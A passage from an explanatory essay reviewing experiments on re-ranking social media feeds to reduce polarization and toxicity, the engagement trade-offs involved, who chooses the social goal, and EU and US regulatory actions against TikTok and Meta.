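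Two of the rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline in users' experience. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news is often unpleasant and people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge post announcing the results, Stray adds that the team never really had a chance to test the rankings on users and improve them first. A company would normally do this, and might avoid some of the decline.

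### Pushing hostile posts down

A shorter experiment on X produced a similar change more directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues followed 1,256 people for ten days in the summer before the election. They had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. Their method builds on one that Jia and colleagues had tested in an online experiment, but not on people's own feeds.

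After three days without changes, one treated group had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week. Another had extra hostile posts inserted, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match their own politics. Each treated group had its own control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group that saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer toward the other party, while the group that saw more ended up 2.5 points colder.

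The two effects are nearly equal, even though the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and the second saw only 23% more. If the effect were proportional to exposure, removing hostile posts should have had about four times the effect of adding them. The confidence intervals are wide (0.2 to 4.1 points of warming, and 0.2 to 4.8 of cooling), so the similarity could be due to chance. Or the inserted posts may have been more prominent than the ones people would otherwise have scrolled past. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that hostile posts affect people than of how much a platform would gain by demoting them.

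People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness, out of 100, when asked while scrolling. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. Nobody surveyed them again, so it isn't known how long the warmer feelings lasted.

The 2.1 points and the Challenge's 1.5 points are not directly comparable, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, while the Challenge's figure also includes reduced warmth toward one's own party. If that reduction accounts for about half of the 1.5 points, the comparable figure is closer to 0.7.

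### Turning down the loudest accounts

The social network Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so researchers can write the whole algorithm instead of reordering the posts a company has selected. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran on Bluesky around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed or a new design called "diversified extremity", which reduces the influence of accounts that post a lot.

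After the election, the engagement feed showed people nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological one. It also made them think people in their network disliked the other party more. The new design showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

Sources disagree about whether the new design filtered posts by content. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), it only limited overactive accounts and made no decisions about content, so the fall in toxicity was a by-product. But Northwestern University lists a lower probability of toxic posts and a higher probability of constructive dialogue among the design's features, as does a published summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. If that description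 is right, the fall in toxicity partly shows that the filter worked, and it isn't good evidence that limiting overactive accounts would be enough.

According to the same summary, the new design didn't significantly reduce perceived animosity, even though the engagement feed had raised it. The design did give people a more accurate idea of what others consider acceptable. Kellogg Insight reports that users of the engagement feed had thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts than they really were, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to them. Correcting that mistake may not make people more polite, because they learn that toxic posts are more acceptable to others than they had thought.

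The result on enjoyment is encouraging, but the new design was compared with an engagement ranking that the researchers built themselves, not with the ones X and Facebook have spent years and large sums developing. Another limitation is that Bluesky's users lean left. Northwestern University also notes that changes in what people posted, liked and shared were small.

### When people prefer the feed that misleads them

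People may also rate a feed highly because it agrees with them. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports a controlled online experiment, and the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes its two stages. First, 500 American liberals and conservatives voted on 72 short posts about six topics, including religion, social media regulation and some factual forecasts. Then 1,000 others gave their views on those topics, read a feed of three posts on each and gave their views again.

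Feeds of posts that the reader's own political side had approved left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method. Participants also rated those posts as more insightful. Posts that both sides had approved brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. Another method, which chose posts that seemed likely to make the group's judgments more accurate, improved accuracy compared with random and engagement-ranked feeds.

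This experiment was a more direct test of bridging than the Challenge, because it used votes from both sides instead of a classifier's predictions. It was also much less realistic, since three posts chosen from a pool of 72 can be a large part of what someone has just read about a topic, and the researchers asked for people's views straight afterwards. The finding about insight is still likely to matter outside the laboratory. Asking users to rate posts is a common alternative to counting clicks, and here it would have favoured the most polarizing feed. The finding also makes the lower ratings of experience in the Challenge harder to interpret, since people may rate a feed lower because it contains fewer posts that flatter them.

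### Does a calmer feed cost engagement?

The clearest evidence that redesigning a feed can reduce engagement comes from hiding toxic posts altogether. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) tested this in a six-week randomized experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. The experiment had 742 participants, according to one of the researchers in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Users shown fewer toxic posts spent less time on the three platforms, viewed less content and saw fewer advertisements. They also moved some of their time to other platforms. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content aroused people's curiosity, which would help explain why users viewed less when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity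 and increasing engagement.

Stray and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. In their paper's title, they claim to reduce polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". They report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. They think this shows that not every platform is already on the Pareto frontier between engagement and benefit to society. Tom Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, welcomes the study but points out that use fell on two of the three platforms, despite the headline.

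The two experiments measured time in the same way, and George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Mateusz Stalinski worked on both, so measurement can't explain why the results disagree. The difference in treatment probably explains at least part of it, because hiding a post leaves the user with less to read, while reordering the feed moves the post further down. The results also disagree less than the titles do, since both experiments found that people used Facebook less.

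In the Challenge, use fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. These changes look tiny in minutes because people spent so little time each day on each site in a desktop browser, but companies care about much smaller percentage changes. Kuaishou's retention system, for example, counted as a success with 0.45% more app openings.

The result is less dramatic for total time across all three platforms, which fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 5% to practically no change. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan the team registered before the experiment, named total time as the main measure and the separate platforms as a further comparison. The fall isn't significant in the main analysis, but it becomes significant if the analysis includes everyone who kept the extension for just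 two days.

There is also a problem with the published figures. The changes in time that Stray and colleagues give for all five rankings are the same, to within 0.001 minutes, as those they give for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. The same is true of likes, shares and other actions. This can hardly be a coincidence, because Diverse Approval had the opposite effect on X. The overall figures probably describe only those two rankings. A simple average of all five gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, so the gain on X would be less than half as large as the headline suggests. (The overall figure for polarization doesn't have this problem. It matches the average of the five.)

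A company would look at time spent on its own platform rather than an average across platforms, since Facebook gets nothing from extra minutes on X. Both of the rankings that significantly reduced polarization also significantly reduced time on Facebook. Reddit could perhaps have used Add News with little loss of user time, and X might have gained user time from Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. Even that is uncertain, because each participant had the new ranking on all three platforms at once. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether changing X alone would have reduced polarization. Among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, the estimated fall in polarization was 0.015 SD, too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the full effect.

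Nobody knows why use of X rose. Stafford guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. That fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter users preferred the less angry chronological selection of political tweets. But Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal to both sides, and people with that ranking used X less. So a calmer feed isn't enough to increase use if it also removes posts that people came for.

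The other experiments don't settle the matter. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but the group shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. If real, those differences would be losses of more than a third and about a sixth, and the experiment was too small to rule them out. The data support a weaker claim than the one in the Challenge's title. A ranking can reduce hostility slightly without a large loss of total use, but it probably reduces use somewhat on some platforms, and the only sign of a gain is on X.

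### Is a change of 1.5 points worth having?

Stray and colleagues compare their result with the long-term trend. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 points undoes about two and a half years of growth. This comparison is generous because a new ranking would lower polarization only once. If the trend continued, polarization would return to its old level after two and a half years, though it would still be lower than it would have been without the change.

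Other methods of reducing animosity have larger effects that don't last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 studies. The treatments reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the effect decayed within two weeks. If it fell steadily to zero over 14 days, everyone would have to repeat the treatment about every 25 days, with the same effect each time, to keep the average reduction at 1.5 points. A feed's ranking, by contrast, reaches people every time they open the app, with no effort on their part.

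That is a good argument for changing feeds, but the Challenge measured people while they still had the new rankings. It shows that the effect can last through months of use, but it didn't test whether the effect would last after a return to the old feed. Stray also describes the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding". The study offers no evidence of compounding, because its main estimate combines the surveys from before the election and before the inauguration, which hides any growth between them.

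Sean Westwood, one of the three researchers behind the review, thinks that treating individuals can't work while politics and the media reward outrage. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), he said such efforts face "a powerful, unending tide". Stray and colleagues make a similar argument for their own approach, since rankings help distribute those rewards. But their experiment also treated individuals, because it changed what participants saw without changing everyone else's rewards.

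A small average effect could still matter if it applied to a hundred million people, especially if it changed how they behave. So far there is no sign that it does. Support for political violence and empathy for the other side didn't change, and researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads to either violence or contempt for democratic rules. The best argument for the result is that three studies with different methods have found small changes in the same direction, though the Meta experiments found none. Levy's experiment, in which Facebook users followed news outlets from the other side, narrowed the gap by about 1 point, and in the experiment on X, warmth shifted by 2.1 points.

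### Would the effect be larger on a whole platform?

Stray and colleagues expect that it would, because their extension couldn't work on phones and missed any effects that come through friends and creators.

Indirect evidence gives little reason to expect that including phones would turn a small effect into a large one. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a web browser, so their ranking should have reached nearly everything those people saw on X. It removed nine tenths of the hostile posts from view, and the effect was still only about 2 points. The experiment lasted a week on one platform, so it doesn't set an upper limit on the effect.

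Evidence is mixed on whether changing one person's feed also affects their friends. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, so their friends' feeds would have been slightly less toxic too. Brady and colleagues found no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared on Bluesky. The Challenge collected 1.2 million posts and comments by its participants, which could add to this evidence, but the team hadn't yet analysed the text when it announced its results.

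The largest unknown is how redesigned feeds would affect creators. None of these experiments changed enough feeds for creators to notice. Politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that brought them readers, but they might also learn to present attacks as personal stories, since Jigsaw's software counts personal stories in a post's favour.

Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that will offer such rankings to users of Bluesky and related apps. People will be able to use it for as long as they like, which should show whether they keep a calmer feed when they aren't paid to. It won't show the effects of changing a whole platform, because its users will probably be people who already wanted less hostility, and creators will still be writing for other feeds too. Testing those effects would require a platform to randomise whole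 regions or communities.

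## Who chooses the social goal, and why would a platform adopt it?

Somebody has to choose a collective goal before a designer can write it into a ranking rule, and the usual goals conflict. Suppose a feed has room for one more post, and the options are an accurate report of police misconduct that one political side dislikes, a touching but made-up rescue story that both sides love, and a good landscape photograph by somebody with forty followers. A rule meant to reduce polarization selects the rescue story, one meant to make beliefs more accurate selects the police report, and one meant to spread exposure selects the photograph. If the goal is less time online, the best choice is whichever post leaves people content to close the app.

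Each goal also favours some people over others. Spreading exposure more widely helps unknown creators but leaves less for established ones, and promoting accuracy gives power to whoever judges what is accurate. Reducing hostility suits people who are content with how things are more than it suits people with a grievance. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about half of the small fall in polarization seems to have come from people feeling less warmly toward their own party. A moderate might welcome that, but a party organiser trying to get supporters to vote would see it as a loss.

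### The case against choosing for people

The most familiar objection to changes made for the user's own good is that they are paternalistic. This objection has less force when the goal is to protect others. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends roughly this distinction. By Mill's standard, a navigation app may keep through traffic out of a village, but a video app may not hide cooking videos from an adult who enjoys them. Hostile posts are a harder case, because they harm others mainly through the actions of people who chose to read them. Mill did not apply the principle to children, and much of the recent legal action against platforms concerns minors.

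Political bias is a problem even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose 30% of one party's posts are hostile and 15% of the other's, perhaps because the first party is angry about being out of power. A platform that demotes hostile posts will then demote twice as large a share of the first party's posts. It could equalise the shares only by applying a looser standard to one party, which is also a political choice.

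Some anger is also justified. In a 1961 Gallup poll, about six in ten respondents disapproved of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on interstate buses. A feed that rewarded broad approval would probably have ranked the riders' posts lower, and one that penalised outrage would have ranked their supporters' posts about the mobs that beat the riders lower too.

Defenders of redesign reply that ranking by engagement is also a choice of values, since somebody at Twitter decided how much more a reply should count than a like. Meta (2025) gives this reply some unintended support in its lawsuit against a California law that restricts personalised feeds for teenagers. The company argues that the First Amendment protects its feeds because they are edited compilations of other people's speech. If so, the feeds reflect editorial judgment, not simply what users want. Meta's argument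 is weakest for feeds ranked purely by engagement, because the 2024 Supreme Court decision it relies on left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

With engagement ranking, nobody has to decide whether a given post is decent or fair, which is an advantage even if no ranking is neutral. Some collective goals share that advantage. A platform can limit how much of a feed comes from its most prolific accounts, or guarantee that new creators' posts are shown to some users, without judging anyone's opinions. Such rules still help some accounts and hurt others, but they give the designer fewer chances to favour a side.

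### What companies gain from a better ranking

If companies choose the goal, they will adopt changes that eventually bring their own users back. For example, YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, and watch time recovered within three months. A company has much less reason to adopt a change that mainly benefits people who don't use its service, or users who would have stayed anyway.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two platforms each have 100 units of user time, and a platform that adopts a calmer ranking loses 3 units, 2 to its rival and 1 to life offline. If only one platform adopts the ranking, it falls to 97 and the rival rises to 102. If both adopt it, each ends up at 99. Either platform can then gain 3 units by abandoning the calmer ranking, whatever the other does. These numbers are invented, but users do move between platforms. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic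 posts from people's feeds, those people moved some of their time elsewhere.

Advertising can also give a platform a financial reason to reduce abusive content, even if viewing time falls. A platform that loses 3% of its viewing time earns as much as before if advertisers pay about 3.1% more per advertisement, and some will pay more to avoid appearing beside abuse. In July 2023, Elon Musk said that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, after many advertisers had left over concerns about content. But advertisers care about what might embarrass them, so they may not object to a feed that is politically one-sided or slightly inaccurate.

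### Letting users choose

Letting users choose avoids most of the objection about paternalism. Bonsai, a research system from Princeton University, asks people to describe the feed they want in ordinary language, then finds, filters and ranks posts to match. In a study published in 2025, Omar El Malki and colleagues tested it with 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. Participants found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to.

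MySky, which also gives Bluesky users a choice of ranking, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. That is a sizable audience for an optional tool, but it is less than 0.2% of the more than 40 million accounts registered on Bluesky by autumn 2025, although many of those accounts are inactive.

Take-up was also low at Meta. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* reports that, according to internal Meta data released through lawsuits, fewer than 2% of young people used some safety tools and fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision.

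Low take-up would matter less if the people who chose the option were those who see the most hostile posts. On a platform with 100 users, for example, ten heavy readers might each see 50 hostile posts a day, while the other ninety see 5 each. A calmer ranking would halve the number for anyone who uses it.

| Who has the calmer ranking | Hostile posts seen per day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 950 | – |
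| 20 light readers who select it | 900 | −5% |
| 20 users chosen at random | 855 | −10% |
| Everyone, except that the heavy readers switch it off | 725 | −24% |
| Everyone | 475 | −50% |

If only light readers select the ranking, it has half the effect it would have if a random group of the same size selected it, and people who write hostile posts keep 95% of their audience. Making it the default has a much larger effect, even if every heavy reader opts out. Nobody has shown that the people who choose calmer feeds generally need them least, and some may choose them because they are struggling. But in the experiment on X, people who had already chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than other users.

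A small group can sometimes change a collective outcome, as the few drivers whom Google rerouted did. But Google rerouted them by default. If drivers had to request the slower route, few would have a selfish reason to do so, because each would bear the whole delay while others got nearly all the benefit. Optional tools are therefore best suited to goals that benefit the people who opt in.

### What European law requires

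The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a company choose its ranking rule but requires it to assess the rule's effects. The strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children, and must consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender.

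The law requires companies to estimate several versions of C(t), from the expression in the first section, and give them some weight, but it doesn't set that weight, λ. It doesn't specify how much polarization is too much, or what to do if reducing one risk increases another. Each company writes the first account of its own risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then has to show that the account is inadequate.

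Article 38 gives users a choice by requiring at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. In October 2025, a Dutch court found that Meta had undermined this choice because Facebook and Instagram didn't keep the user's setting. BetaNews' *Meta could be forced to make massive changes to timelines* reported the judge's view that a choice that doesn't persist "runs counter to the purpose of the DSA". Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules* reported that the court gave Meta two weeks to make the setting permanent and easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for failing to comply.

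A permanent setting respects users' decisions, but it may not improve much else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that Meta has offered a chronological feed in the EU for years without measurable evidence that young people are more satisfied or better off. Perhaps the feed doesn't help, too few people use it, or nobody has measured the effect well.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can apply through national regulators for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. This makes it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own feed. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 doesn't give researchers the right to change the ranking in a random set of regions and measure what happens, a test that would capture effects passing through friends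 and creators.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission has started applying these rules to recommender design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations breached the DSA, because constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the fine could reach about $11 billion.

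The Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on the "For You" feed itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. This is the same feedback loop as in the news app with two topics, but here the content can do harm when it is repeated. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that TikTok treats repeated viewing of such videos as a positive sign of interest. TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

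TikTok already has a diversity rule for this problem, called dispersion, which avoids showing similar videos in a row when their theme is allowed but may become harmful with repetition. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company's 2025 risk report supports its claim that such measures work. TikTok rated the risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. But it based the lower rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets five dieting videos in a row. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it allows.

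That criticism is convincing, and TikTok could answer it with an ordinary experiment. It could switch dispersion off for a small random group and, after someone lingers on a video about weight loss, count how many of the next hundred videos are on the same theme. Interference would matter much less than in a test of polarization, because most of the effect is on the person watching. Rabbit holes are therefore one of the easier harms for a regulator to prove or rule out, although a count of similar videos would not show how much they damage anyone's health.

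The findings don't yet require TikTok to change anything. The company can respond to the evidence before the Commission makes a final decision, and Isola told Stokel-Walker that the appeals process in earlier cases had taken a year or more. Gizmodo reports that Meta is testing a similar rule of its own, to stop teenagers from seeing too many posts about nutrition, weightlifting or anxiety in one go.

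### What Meta agreed to in the United States

American states have relied on lawsuits. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to settle with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, who had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement needed court approval. News reports gave several totals for the settlement, which mostly measure different things.

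| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $12.1 or $12.2 billion | Payments guaranteed under the multistate settlement |
| About $5 billion | Further payments, due only if rivals accept comparable terms |
| $17.1 billion | The guaranteed and conditional payments together |
| Over $1 billion | A separate settlement with Texas |
| About $18 billion | The maximum for all the states, including Texas |

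The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* gives the lower guaranteed figure, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) gives the higher one. Rounding could explain the gap. ABC13 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026) covers the Texas agreement, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) adds the two together.

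Most of the changes required by Meta's settlement limit when and how long teenagers can use the apps, including a default cap of two hours a day and a block at night. The settlement changes much less about what they see. Meta must offer users under 18 a feed that isn't personalised, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the ranked feed remains the default and Meta only has to remind teenagers of the alternative four times a year. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University observed in Jackson (2026), *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that the option also covers only the home feed. Rosenblat would have preferred a feed built from topics and people that users select.

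Parents can make the chronological feed the default for their child, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Fewer than 1% of young users are under parental supervision, so this would affect very few of them today. More parents may enrol because only a parent can lift the time limit, but those who sign up to give a child more time may not want a stricter feed.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and whether the changes work. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor gets access to staff, systems and raw data, and that Meta must correct any material weakness but need not follow the auditor's other recommendations. The public will see only summaries that leave out confidential material. If the auditor randomly assigned teenagers to the two feeds, the settlement could contribute more through the evidence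 it produces about ranking than through the changes to ranking it requires.

The conditional payments address the problem of competition. If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept similar restrictions and payments, the daily limit on Meta's apps falls to one hour and lasts ten years instead of five. Fortune (2026) described the settlement in a headline as a play to box in TikTok and YouTube. That may be part of Meta's motive, since Meta loses less from limits if teenagers can't move to another app, but Meta would also owe about $5 billion more. Apart from that payment, shared restrictions correspond to the move from 97 units of time to 99 in the example with two platforms.

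A settlement also avoids a constitutional question a law would raise. Critics quoted by Jackson argue that courts would have struck down some of these requirements if a legislature had imposed them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that the duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead to censorship of material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health, and that users may have no legal way to challenge it. A negotiated rule can bind a company quickly but give the people it affects less say than legislation would.

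### Does it matter who owns the recommender?

Pedreschi and colleagues argue that the underlying obstacle is that a few companies own the "means of recommendation", a phrase that echoes Marx's "means of production". These companies hold the data and decide what the system optimises, so the people who suffer the collective harms can't redesign it. If this is right, options and fines will achieve little while ownership stays concentrated.

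Market concentration can help with some collective goals, though. Suppose a detour adds 1 minute to one driver's trip and saves other drivers 3 minutes in total. If 20% of drivers use an app, its users get only 0.6 of those minutes, so recommending the detour makes them worse off on average. If 80% use it, its users get 2.4 minutes, and the company has a reason to recommend the detour. Splitting that company into four equal ones would remove the reason. But the calculation leaves out people outside the market, such as the residents of Leonia, even if every driver uses the same app.

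New owners may not choose better goals either. American investors bought into TikTok's US business in January 2026, and Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University, told Stokel-Walker that its logic would probably become significantly different from that of other versions. If so, ownership matters, but only because it changes who chooses the goal. Public ownership frees a designer from advertisers but doesn't guarantee success, and the test at Pass Culture, the French government's app, was inconclusive. Bluesky goes furthest in opening up ranking, but most people have to learn that an alternative exists and then choose it.

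Concentrated ownership therefore doesn't always block reform. The Dutch court ordered a change to Meta's apps without changing who owns them, and Google tested a collective goal voluntarily. Platforms' control of data and experiments is a more convincing obstacle. Only TikTok can measure how long its rabbit holes last, and the team behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge couldn't change feeds on people's phones or what creators were rewarded for. Regulators could reduce the platforms' advantage without changing ownership by requiring the largest ones to run region-wide experiments designed by outsiders and to publish the results.
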